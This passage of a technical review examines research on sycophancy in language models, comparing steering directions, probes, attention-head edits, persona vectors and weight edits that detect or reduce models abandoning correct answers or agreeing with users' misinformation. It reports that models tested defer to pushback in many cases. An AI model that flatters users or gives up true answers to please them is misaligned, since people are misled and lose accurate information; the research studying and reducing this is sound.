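| Qwen3-30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

The ratios for agreement are weaker evidence of separate directions than they seem. On the strictly filtered questions, the unedited model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues could only steer towards false agreement and away from genuine agreement. A single direction for general agreement would have given the same results. Pushing along it would raise false agreement while genuine agreement stayed at its maximum, and pushing against it would lower genuine agreement while false agreement stayed near zero.

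Another of their results is harder to explain with a single direction. Before steering, they removed from each behaviour's direction anything that lay along the directions for the other two. Steering with what remained still changed mainly the target behaviour.

They also steered Qwen3-30B on TruthfulQA questions, where both kinds of agreement could rise or fall. Across 2,451 answers, subtracting the false-agreement direction lowered agreement with the user's misinformation by 4.5 percentage points, from 49.8% to 45.3%, and genuine agreement by 0.2 points. Adding the direction raised false agreement by 2.9 points and genuine agreement by 0.1. The reported selectivity of 25.7 is the average of 4.5/0.2 and 2.9/0.1.

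That figure is very imprecise, because changes of 0.2 and 0.1 points amount to only about five answers and two or three answers, respectively. Genuine agreement also had little room to fall, as it started at only 6.2%. Relative to their starting rates, false agreement fell by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%, a ratio of about three. Steering along the genuine-agreement direction had a selectivity of 3.5 by the original measure. The results suggest that the two kinds of agreement can change separately, but the practical benefit was small. Even at a steering strength of 32, compared with 4 on the filtered questions, the model sided with misinformation in 45% of its answers.

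### Deference or falsehood?

False agreement always comes with a false answer and genuine agreement with a true one, so the two directions may differ only because the answers differ in truth. This is a serious possibility because eight of the nine datasets come from Marks and Tegmark's research on how models represent true and false statements, and Vennemeyer and colleagues also recorded activations at the end of a statement, as Marks and Tegmark did.

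Some algebra shows how much truth could explain. Suppose that the network has a vector A for agreement and a vector T for truth, at right angles to each other, and nothing specific to deference. Relative to the overall average, the activations for the four kinds of reply are then:

- genuine agreement: A + T
- false agreement: A − T
- correct disagreement: −A + T
- incorrect disagreement: −A − T

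If all four are equally common, the difference in means between false agreement and the rest points along A − T, and the one for genuine agreement points along A + T. The cosine between these directions is

(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²).

When T is 7% as long as A, the cosine is 0.99. At 50% it is 0.6, and at 93% it is 0.07. A truth signal that grew stronger through the layers could therefore produce the reported figures without any separate representation of deference. (The calculation leaves out the step that combines the nine datasets.)

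The same two vectors could explain the steering results. Adding A − T pushes the model towards agreeing and towards answering falsely. When the user's claim is false, both pushes favour the user's answer, so false agreement rises. When the claim is true, the pushes oppose each other, so genuine agreement may barely change. Subtracting A + T pushes the model away from agreeing and away from answering truthfully, so both pushes work against a true claim but oppose each other on a false one.

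Vennemeyer and colleagues don't test this explanation. They call the relation between false agreement and honesty an open question, and their classifier puts correct and incorrect disagreement in one category. But their data would allow a test. If only A and T matter, subtracting genuine agreement from false agreement gives −2T, and so does subtracting correct disagreement from incorrect disagreement. If the two differences pointed in clearly different directions, the network would be representing something more than the truth of the answer.

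The best evidence against the truth explanation comes from Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes barely detected the answers that Llama-3.3-70B had switched to suit the user. If deference were mostly falsehood, the probes should have detected them. But the model chose those answers itself, whereas Vennemeyer's false replies came from templates, and the unedited model would almost never have given them. Activations recorded after a scripted "18 − 12 = 5" may well reflect little except that the statement is false.

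Ying and colleagues also isolated a direction that predicted deferential answers but not other kinds of falsehood, and used it to steer Llama-3.1-8B. On factual questions with no user opinion, steering along it reduced the correct answer's lead over a wrong one, while steering along most directions specific to other kinds of truth slightly increased it. So steering along a direction can affect ordinary factual answers even if the direction specifically detects deference.

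Subtracting A − T would reduce false agreements under either explanation, but the side effects depend on which one is right. An edit with a truth component could change answers to questions on which the user has expressed no view.

### Facts and opinions

Opinions have no correct answer, so they help separate deference from falsehood. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* compares factual and opinion conversations. In the factual ones, the user makes a false claim and the model corrects it. In the opinion ones, the user states a strong opinion and the model takes a more neutral position. In both, the user pushes back with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." The model defers if it then accepts the false claim or adopts the opinion as its own.

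The researchers wrote the opening exchanges with GPT-5-mini and had Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B generate the final replies. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 labels. The researchers then trained probes and computed steering directions on one kind of conversation, and tested them on both. The table gives the probes' AUROC and the range, in percentage points, over which steering could move the rate of deference. "Same" means the probe or direction came from the kind of conversation it was tested on.

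| Test | Gemma, same | Gemma, other | Llama, same | Llama, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting factual deference | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Detecting opinion deference | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Steering factual deference | 68 | 64 | 22 | 11 |
| Steering opinion deference | 80 | 82 | 59 | 19 |

Gemma seems to have one direction for deference on both facts and opinions. The cosine between its factual and opinion directions was 0.84, and each worked about equally well on both kinds of conversation. This overlap is hard to explain as a representation of falsehood, since the opinion direction came from conversations without a correct answer. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11, and much less of the effect carried over from one kind of conversation to the other. The Llama result resembles Pandey's finding that agreement on matters of taste uses some of the same attention heads as agreement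 with factual errors, but a direction almost at right angles. The number of deference directions may therefore depend on the model.

The probe results are less convincing than the steering results because the probes read activations at the end of the reply. By then, the model has often written something like "You are absolutely right", whatever the topic. A simple classifier using only the words of Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as high as the probes. On Llama's replies, it scored 0.88 and 0.84, so the activations added somewhat more there.

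*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* also tests whether separate edits help in Llama. Steering with a single direction, computed from both kinds of conversation, lowered factual deference to 11% and opinion deference to 14% at best without damaging too many replies. With separate factual and opinion directions, each with its own strength, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. Separate directions should do somewhat better anyway, because searching over two strengths gives more chances to find a low rate, and the single direction is roughly one of the available combinations. This could easily explain the small gain on facts. The halving on opinions is more promising, but it needs confirmation with strengths chosen on separate data.

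Llama's two directions were nearly at right angles, yet each still had some effect on the other kind of deference. A cosine near zero is therefore not proof of independence. Ying and colleagues explain why this is so for probes. Activations vary a great deal along some dimensions and hardly at all along most others, but the ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally. They weight it by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

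weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb).

The directions a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the first number in the activations has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, and they vary independently, the weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98. Probes along a and b would then give almost the same scores, because nearly all the variation in the activations is in the first number. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well Ying's probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

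For the same reason, Vennemeyer's cosine of 0.07 could understate what false and genuine agreement have in common. Directions computed from roles that a model plays are nearly at right angles to the direction from Contrastive Activation Addition, and they too could have more in common with it than the angle suggests.

### A mixture of personality traits?

A different proposal is that sycophancy has no direction of its own and is a combination of more basic traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, start from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits. One of their examples is

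v(sycophancy) ≈ v(agreeableness) − v(conscientiousness).

If this were right, developers could adjust only the traits that cause harmful agreement. Jain and colleagues computed directions for sycophancy and the six traits in four small Llama and Qwen models. The sycophancy direction was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to conscientiousness, which counts against the example. It was also similar to honesty-humility, which they attribute to modesty, although another of their proposed formulas subtracts modesty. They planned steering experiments to test the formulas but report only similarities, which can't show that the traits produce sycophancy.

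An overlapping team extended the idea in *Gotta Catch them all* by having Gemma-2-9B play three characters: one who agrees out of warmth, one to win approval, and one to avoid conflict. Each character responded to 948 situations, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report. The researchers then subtracted the model's activations when it played a neutral character in the same situations, to find how each sycophantic character shifted the activations.

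The three characters' shifts were fairly similar. The cosine similarity was 0.87 between warm and conflict-averse, 0.75 between warm and approval-seeking, and 0.63 between approval-seeking and conflict-averse. Directions common to all three accounted for about 40% of the variation in the shifts, and the researchers argue that an ordinary steering vector captures this common part. A probe could still identify the character perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

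That separation is not surprising, since each character had a different system prompt. To check whether the prompts were responsible, the researchers wrote 80 scenarios without any character description. A probe trained on these identified the intended form of sycophancy 96.7% of the time at layer 18. But each form had its own trigger, such as a hostile boss or the chance of a promotion, so the probe may have recognized the kind of scenario instead. The directions from the two experiments also barely aligned, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.12. The researchers acknowledge that regularities in the text could explain the separation, and they have not yet tested whether steering can turn one form into another. They have stronger evidence for a common component than for three distinct mechanisms.

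### Why a coarse direction can still work

Panickssery and colleagues used one direction to change sycophancy in written answers, without separating these forms. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain this with an argument from Nora Belrose's *Diff-in-Means Concept Editing Is Worst-Case Optimal* (2023), a blog post from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. Belrose shows that a difference in means can change a feature inside a network even when the researchers' labels don't match that feature exactly.

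Suppose researchers label replies as sycophantic or not, but the network has a narrower feature for false agreement. The feature's strength for an activation h is β · h plus a constant. Belrose assumes only that this score predicts the labels better than giving every reply the same prediction would. The average score must then be higher for replies labelled sycophantic than for the others. The gap between the two averages is β · d, where d is the difference in means, so β · d is positive. Adding d therefore always strengthens the feature, and subtracting d always weakens it.

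For example, let d be (1, 0), and suppose the network has one feature for false agreement with weights (1, 2) and another for praise with weights (1, −1). Adding d raises both scores by 1. Adding (0, 1) instead raises the false agreement score by 2 but lowers the praise score by 1. Any direction that doesn't line up with d could lower a feature's score in this way, because a feature could fit the labels and still have large opposing weights at right angles to d. The difference in means is therefore the safest choice when researchers don't know which feature the network uses.

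The guarantee covers the direction of the change but not its size, so one form of sycophancy may fall sharply while another hardly changes. It also assumes that the network reads its features linearly, and that the features influence what the model writes.

The same guarantee also applies to unwanted features. If the user is wrong in every example, and the sycophantic replies agree while the others disagree, then a feature for agreement in general also predicts the labels. Subtracting the direction weakens that feature along with the one for false agreement, which could make the model more likely to reject correct claims.

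## How much does steering at run time reduce deference?

A direction that mixes several forms of sycophancy can still be useful if steering along it makes a model defer less. Run-time steering has had uneven results. In one of the better-controlled experiments, it halved one small model's sycophancy rate and barely changed another's. Some studies report larger reductions, but a model that has stopped answering sensibly could produce the same numbers.

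### Steering a few attention heads

Genadi and colleagues compared steering the residual stream, the output of the MLP layers and the output of individual attention heads in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. At each location, they trained linear probes to distinguish replies that abandon a correct answer under pushback from replies that keep it. They then used the probes' weights as directions for steering the models away from deference. For the attention heads, they simultaneously steered those with the most accurate probes, and searched for the best number of heads and steering strength.

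Probe accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to where steering works. In Gemma, the probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% on MLP output around layer 10, while only a small group of heads in the middle layers gave high accuracy. But only steering the heads clearly lowered the sycophancy rate on TruthfulQA:

| Change to the model | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
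| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in MLP output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Random direction in MLP output | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction in selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction in selected heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |

Steering along random directions also made Llama less deferential. In the attention heads, it lowered the deference rate by 9 points, a third as much as steering along the probe direction did. Steering along the probe directions lowered the rate by 7.5 points in the residual stream and 7.3 points in the MLP output. A random direction in the MLP output lowered it by 7.0 points, so these drops may have little to do with any link between the probe directions and deference.

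The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is the right size, Gemma abandoned 35 of its 86 correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama went from abandoning 44 of 85 to abandoning 21 of 84, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Steered models still corrected wrong first answers after pushback, which suggests that steering didn't lower the rate by making them stubborn. Counts calculated from the reported accuracies show that corrections went from 19 of 78 wrong answers to 29 of 74 in Gemma, and from 20 of 79 to 18 of 80 in Llama. Steering also left the accuracy of first answers almost unchanged, going from 52.4% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 51.8% to 51.2% in Llama.

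The steered replies could still sound deferential. In the dinosaur conversation, the steered Gemma apologized and told the user, "You are absolutely correct to question me!" before repeating its correct answer. Not every change was an improvement. When asked about the original colour of Greek and Roman statues, the steered model said that most had a whitish, natural appearance, although they were in fact painted.

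### Results on other questions

Llama improved much less when Genadi and colleagues repeated the test on a different split of TruthfulQA, with the same steering strength and number of heads. Its accuracy after pushback rose by 3.6 points, from 36.0% to 39.6%, compared with 12.1 points in the main experiment. Gemma's gain fell less, from 11.0 points to 9.7. The second test used a different judge model, which could account for some of the change, but Llama's larger gain in the main experiment may also be partly due to a favourable choice of settings or questions.

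They then applied the best settings from TruthfulQA to subsets of MMLU and of ARC, a set of school science questions. The table gives the sycophancy rates:

| Change to the model | Gemma, MMLU | Gemma, ARC | Llama, MMLU | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 52.4% | 63.9% | 53.4% |
| System prompt | 52.1% | 53.8% | 58.3% | 49.6% |
| Random direction in selected heads | 53.8% | 52.6% | 61.9% | 51.8% |
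| Probe direction in selected heads | 44.4% | 51.5% | 58.8% | 46.7% |

In all four cases, steering lowered the rate by 0.9 to 7.6 points and did better than the random direction. The system prompt did slightly better than steering for Llama on MMLU. After steering, both models still abandoned 44% to 59% of their correct answers on these questions.

### Truthfulness and resistance to pushback

Genadi and colleagues found that steering Gemma against the sycophancy direction lowered its sycophancy rate with little change in first-answer accuracy. To test whether greater truthfulness could explain this, they also steered along the truthful direction from Li's inference-time intervention. That made both the first and second answers more accurate, but had little effect on how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

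The two directions had an average cosine of −0.22 across heads, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The negative sign is expected because one direction points towards giving up correct answers and the other towards true ones. Moving away from deference therefore also moves the activation slightly towards truthfulness. About a third of the 32 heads with the most accurate probes were the same for both directions. Their different effects on behaviour are better evidence that the two directions are separable than the cosine is.

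Genadi and colleagues also found that, while the model writes its second answer, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attend mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology. The 32 heads with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. They suggest that steering these heads works by reducing attention to the disagreement. This can't be the direct effect, because they add the direction to a head's output, after the head's attention to each token has been computed. The edit could counteract what the head has copied from the disagreement, or change the attention of heads in later layers.

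### Why a readable signal may be a poor place to intervene

A probe can succeed by detecting any difference between deferring and steadfast replies, whether or not that difference affects the answer. In Genadi and colleagues' example of a training pair, the deferring reply opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", and the steadfast one with "I understand your doubt, but actually". A probe could tell these apart by detecting the apology. Bohacek and colleagues' probes classified replies as sycophantic, neutral or rejecting with 94.5% to 97.3% accuracy at all eleven layers they tested, and such uniform accuracy is little help in choosing where to steer.

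Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, describe what else steering requires. Suppose a small step v along a direction should make certain tokens more probable. The change in their total probability is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

J converts the step into changes in the output logits, and r is 1 for the chosen tokens and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three factors are:

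- capacity, σ(Jv), which is how strongly the step affects the output at all
- responsiveness, σ(r), which is low when the chosen tokens are already almost certain or almost impossible
- alignment, corr(r, Jv), which is how well the changes in the output favour the chosen tokens over others

For example, suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, the user's answer 0.3 and a third answer 0.1. A step along some direction raises the logit of the user's answer by 0.1 and lowers that of the correct answer by 0.1. The three factors are then 0.09, 0.46 and 0.95. Their product is 0.039, so the probability of the user's answer rises to about 0.34. If the step were instead along a direction that later layers mostly ignored, and the logits changed by only 0.001, the probability would rise by 0.0004, even though a probe could read both directions equally well. If the probabilities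 had started at 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10, the original step would have raised the probability of the user's answer by only 0.002.

Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The output was highly sensitive to only a few dozen directions at a time, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. Differences in means had 26.4% more capacity than the directions of linear probes. Restricting probes to the directions that strongly affect the output improved steering by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%.

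This suggests that Genadi and colleagues' results in the residual stream may have been weak partly because they steered there only with probe directions, and not only because of the location. Panickssery and colleagues and Vennemeyer and colleagues changed sycophancy in the residual stream using differences in means. Genadi and colleagues' comparison between locations was also uneven, since their head edit could act on many heads across several layers, while their residual edit acted on a single layer.

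Other evidence does favour editing heads. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses differences in means to control a model's persona, and compares editing a few selected heads with editing the whole residual stream. Editing the heads produced the desired persona with much less damage to the text's coherence. This may be because editing the residual stream also disturbs information that later layers use for other purposes.

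Steering along a direction may also change the output strongly, but not in the intended way. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, although always guessing the more common type would have scored 66.7%. Liu tried 29 ways of steering against the failures, and none reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 questions. A programming error is unlikely to explain this, because the same code steered refusals successfully.

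The failure direction overlapped heavily with a general direction separating correct from incorrect answers. Steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, which suggests that the model uses it to do the task. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes the opposite problem. Steering had no effect when a concept was present in the activations but its direction did not line up with the output.

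### Using personas instead of examples of sycophancy

Kelkar and colleagues tested whether directions computed for other purposes could reduce sycophancy. They took role vectors from the public collection behind *The Assistant Axis*. Each vector is a model's average activation while it plays a role, minus its average activation as an ordinary assistant. They steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B towards three critical roles, Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, and compared the results with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA).

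The test used philosophy questions with two options. Kelkar and colleagues computed the CAA direction from questions about politics and language research, and chose steering strengths on a separate set of questions. Before steering, the sycophancy logit was 1.01 in Gemma and 3.00 in Qwen, and the models chose the answer that suited the user 59.7% and 84% of the time. The table gives the changes in the logit and, in percentage points, in the share of agreeing answers:

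| Direction | Gemma, logit | Gemma, answers | Qwen, logit | Qwen, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |
| Random, at CAA's strength | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −5.3 |

On average, the three roles lowered the logit 68% as much as CAA did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing, despite the lower percentage, because random directions had little effect in that model. In Qwen, random directions had 39% of the roles' average effect and 56% of CAA's. Their effects also varied so much that the effects of CAA and the Judge vector were only about one standard deviation beyond the random average.

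Qwen's strong initial preferences may explain this. If a disturbance halved every difference in log-probability, the average logit would fall from 3.00 to 1.50 without changing any answers. Random directions did lower Qwen's logit much more noticeably than its share of agreeing answers. The Judge vector did the same, so much of its effect in Qwen may be a general weakening of preferences. Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and CAA changed many more answers than random directions did, which suggests a more specific effect.

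The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the CAA direction, with absolute cosines below 0.17. At the strengths used in Gemma, the part of a role vector along CAA would be at most 17% of the CAA edit. If the effect scaled with the size of the edit, this part would lower the logit by at most 0.15, but the observed drops were 0.52 to 0.71. So the role vectors probably don't work just by containing a little of the CAA direction. However, Kelkar and colleagues caution that two different directions could still act through the same later layers.

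A role's meaning doesn't reliably predict how steering with it affects sycophancy. Steering towards agreeable roles, such as Collaborator and Peacekeeper, did not consistently increase sycophancy. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced it in both models, but Kelkar and colleagues had to add them in Gemma and subtract them in Qwen. They left these two roles and two other directions out of the main comparison, and acknowledge that this limits any general claim about critical personas.

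In an earlier abstract, Kelkar and colleagues wrote that persona steering, unlike CAA, preserved accuracy when the user was right, and that sycophancy was better understood as a property of the model's persona. They make neither claim in the current version. The apparent advantage in accuracy came from a keyword search of Qwen's answers to 16 factual questions. The search marked the CAA-steered model as hedging when its answer plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4.

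When an AI reviewer regraded the answers, the unedited model and the versions steered with CAA, Skeptic and Judge each scored 16 out of 16. Devil's Advocate scored 13, and its other three answers were unclear. This is only a small check for side effects. The reviewer knew which edit had produced each answer, most of the saved answers were cut off, and Kelkar and colleagues did not test general abilities.

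### Steering against the words that sway the model

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* examines which words in the prompt influence the answer. The researchers gave five 8-billion-parameter models 285 MMLU questions, each with a wrong answer from one or two fictional experts, so the test measures deference to a third party rather than to the user. They scored every token with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the chosen answer's logit.

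In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, text about the expert received a larger share of the positive scores when the model deferred than when it answered correctly. In four of the five models, the expert's claim also accounted for more of that share than the credentials did. These results are less informative than they seem, because the claim contains the letter that a deferring model chooses, and any copying of that letter would raise the claim's score.

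To build a steering vector, the researchers replaced the five highest-scoring tokens in a prompt with blank padding and recorded how the last token's activation changed. They averaged this difference over up to 50 prompts where the model had deferred. During steering, they rescaled each edited activation to its original length.

The share of answers that matched the expert's wrong claim fell in all 30 combinations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 76.5% to 24.3% when the claim came before the expert's credentials. The largest drop was from 96.1% to 25.1%, in Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct with two experts. The smallest was from 50.4% to 43.5%, in the base version of Llama 3.1.

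Many of the best results are close to 25%, which is also what a model would score by guessing among four options or by always choosing the same letter. Three combinations, involving two different models, ended at exactly 24.3%. That would be a strange coincidence if the models' answers still depended on the questions, but it would make sense if all three combinations produced the same letter every time. A model that ignored the expert, answered 60% of questions correctly and spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options would match the expert's claim only about 13% of the time.

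The researchers interpret the similar final rates as a sign that steering suppresses deference, but they don't report accuracy after steering, which would show whether the model was guessing instead. They also don't report a test with random vectors. They chose the layer and strength from 20 settings using 72 cases that they also included in the evaluation. Rates on those cases were as low as 13.3%, which is some evidence against guessing, although trying 20 settings on so few cases would produce some low rates even if the model were guessing.

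The published method subtracts the activation without the influential words from the activation with them, then adds the resulting vector. If the vector captured the expert's influence, adding it should increase deference rather than reduce it. The formula may have the wrong sign, or the vector may represent something else. In one published example, nine of the ten highest-scoring tokens came from the neutral classroom framing, so removing the top five would have left the expert's claim largely intact.

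### Turning off features that grow with flattery

Bohacek and colleagues used their seven levels of rewritten replies to select features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. They kept features whose average activation rose or stayed the same at each step from neutral to most sycophantic, and called them cascading linear features. They then either set these features to zero or pushed them in the opposite direction.

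They evaluated the edits on 50 prompts in which users describe themselves and ask for an opinion. A judge model looked for three traits from the ELEPHANT benchmark: validating the user, being indirect, and accepting the user's framing. The score is the share of these traits present, from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cascading features set to zero, best version | 0.33 |
| System prompts against sycophancy | 0.33 and 0.37 |
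| Persona vector | 0.43 |
| Features chosen from simple pairs | 0.45 and 0.47 |

The results don't include an average for the unedited model, so we can't tell how much any method reduced sycophancy. Bohacek and colleagues tried ten versions of their own edit, which scored from 0.33 to 0.48. They chose the best version using the same 50 prompts they used to compare the methods, which probably exaggerates its advantage over the persona vector. Setting the features to zero added about 10% overhead to running the model, but the researchers did not test its general abilities.

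They also checked what the features represent. Across replies, the features' total activation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with flattery and 0.71 with over-eagerness. It had a correlation of only 0.03 with each of two other behaviors, conforming to the user's beliefs and failing to correct a false assumption, which is no higher than for random features. This is probably because they made the examples by telling a model to rewrite text with more compliments and enthusiasm but keep the core information the same. The edit may make replies less flattering, but there is little reason to expect it to stop a model from abandoning a correct answer.

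### Comparing the results

The table collects the main results. The control column gives the closest available comparison with another edit or with guessing.

| Method | Model | Test | Before | After | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads (Genadi and colleagues) | Gemma-3-4B | Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 40.7% | 34.4% | 45.1% (random direction) |
| Selected heads (Genadi and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B | Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 51.7% | 25.0% | 42.7% (random direction) |
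| Critical roles, average of three (Kelkar and colleagues) | Gemma 2 27B | Sycophancy logit on philosophy questions | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.86 (random directions) |
| Critical roles, average of three (Kelkar and colleagues) | Qwen 3 32B | Sycophancy logit on philosophy questions | 3.00 | 1.07 | 2.24 (random directions) |
| Attribution-guided steering (*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Answers matching an expert's wrong claim | 76.5% | 24.3% | About 25% (guessing) |
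| Cascading features (Bohacek and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic traits in replies, from 0 to 1 | Not reported | 0.33 | 0.43 (persona vector) |

Ranking these methods by the size of the drop would be misleading, even where two rows both use percentages. Genadi and colleagues count only questions that the model first answered correctly, while the attribution-guided test counts all questions. If an edit damaged a model so badly that it guessed among four options, the model would match the expert's wrong claim 25% of the time. For a model that started at 76.5%, that would look like a large drop in deference. On a four-option version of the pushback test, a model that guessed only when answering again after the pushback would abandon 75% of its correct answers, which would look like a severe increase in deference.

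The models' initial rates of deference also differ, and a model that defers on nearly every question has more room to improve than one that defers on 40%. The pressure applied to the model varies too, from simple expressions of doubt to an opinion attributed to a professor, as does the effort spent tuning each edit. A fair ranking would require testing every method on the same model and questions, with settings chosen on separate data and random directions of equal strength for comparison.

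## Can the edit be made permanent, or applied only when needed?

Most run-time steering adds the same vector on every prompt, including those where the user is right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested how this affects Llama-3-8B-Instruct by having users state opposite views in separate conversations, for example that the Earth is flat and that it is round. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, mostly matters of taste such as cats versus dogs, steering cut agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with correct statements about settled facts by 20%.

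Building the edit into the weights makes it permanent and saves computation at run time, but the edit still applies to every prompt. Other methods vary the edit with the model's activations, so it is large only when there seems to be something to correct.

### Shrinking the strongest direction in one matrix

Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, edits a single weight matrix in one MLP layer. The edit relies on singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix W into a sum of simple parts:

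W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each part measures how far the input lies along a direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs it along a direction uᵢ. The parts with the largest singular values make up the dominant singular subspace, where the matrix amplifies its input most.

Compression lowers these largest values, and amplification raises them. In the simplest case, multiplying σ₁ by a factor c changes the output for an input h to

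W′h = Wh − (1 − c)σ₁(v₁ · h)u₁.

Suppose W triples the first number of its input and leaves the second alone, so that (2, 1) becomes (6, 1). Editing W with c = 0.5 changes that output to (3, 1). The input (0, 1) gives (0, 1) with or without the edit. So the permanent edit changes the output only to the extent that the input lies along v₁, rather than adding the same vector to every output.

Noël's *Belief Without Justification* reports that compressing a direction more strongly at one layer steadily lowered the sycophancy rate on forced-choice questions in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The reductions ranged from 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying the same direction raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts, which is evidence that the direction does more than keep the model working normally. If the questions had two options, a model that guessed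 would agree with the user half the time. Guessing could then explain a 31-point fall but not a 77-point fall, which would leave the rate at 23% or lower. A general tendency to contradict the user could explain either.

Noël finds the direction without any examples of deference. The method computes a signal-to-noise ratio from each layer's singular values, then uses it to choose the layer and to keep the size of the edit, α, well below 1/ratio. With a ratio of 20, α should be far smaller than 0.05. But singular values don't identify anything specific to users or their opinions, so the dominant direction probably carries other information too. That would help explain why aggressive compression damaged general ability. In Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small Google model, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning, but a gain in one model is weak evidence about others.

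Mistral-7B-v0.3 was the exception among the eleven. Noël predicted from its singular values that no single direction would carry its deference, and the edit failed. It was also the only model that Noël classes as using sliding-window attention throughout, in which each token draws only on recent tokens, but one exception can't show that this type of attention caused the failure.

Editing a single MLP matrix could reduce deference even if a few attention heads carry the user's opinion. The heads may bring the opinion to the token where the model answers, and an MLP layer may then turn it into a preference for an option. If so, interrupting either step would reduce deference.

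Fierro and Roger make a permanent edit by fine-tuning a model separately on two small datasets, once to produce a behaviour and once to produce its opposite. They subtract one set of weight changes from the other, then add the difference to the original model's weights or subtract it from them. This requires examples and two training runs, but the edit can change many weight matrices at once, so it might suit models in which deference has no single location.

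### Reweighting attention heads

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CAUSM*, choose attention heads with the help of a causal model. It divides the network's internal representations into those that determine the right answer and those that are merely correlated with it through the user's preference. If the answer depended only on the first kind, changing the stated preference would not change it. In symbols,

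I(P; Y | Z) = 0,

where P is the preference, Y the answer and Z the representation. The left side is the conditional mutual information, or how much P still reveals about Y once Z is known.

Li, Tang and colleagues can't compute this quantity exactly, so they estimate it from the model's loss L on the correct answer. They learn a weight for every head that minimizes

L(P) + γ × max |L(P) − L(P̄)|,

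where P̄ is an altered preference and γ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the loss is 2.0 when the user favours a wrong answer and 0.5 after the alteration. With γ = 1, the total is 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5. Head weights that bring both losses to 1.0 would lower the total to 1.0. Training alternates between finding the alteration that changes the loss most and adjusting the head weights, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

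The learned weights rank the heads by their relation to sycophancy. The researchers then either remove the top ten heads or subtract a direction from the output of selected heads. This direction is the difference between a head's output with the original preference and with the altered one. They tested both edits in Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA questions with four kinds of hint, in which an unsure user says that a correct or incorrect answer is, or is not, the right one:

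| Change to the model | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the worst hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 42.8% | 22.7% |
| Removing heads found with linear probes | 44.7% | 23.8% |
| Removing heads found with path patching | 45.7% | 25.4% |
| Removing heads found with the causal model | 47.2% | 31.0% |
| Shifting those heads along a CCS direction | 44.1% | 25.6% |
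| Shifting those heads along a CAA direction | 47.8% | 30.7% |
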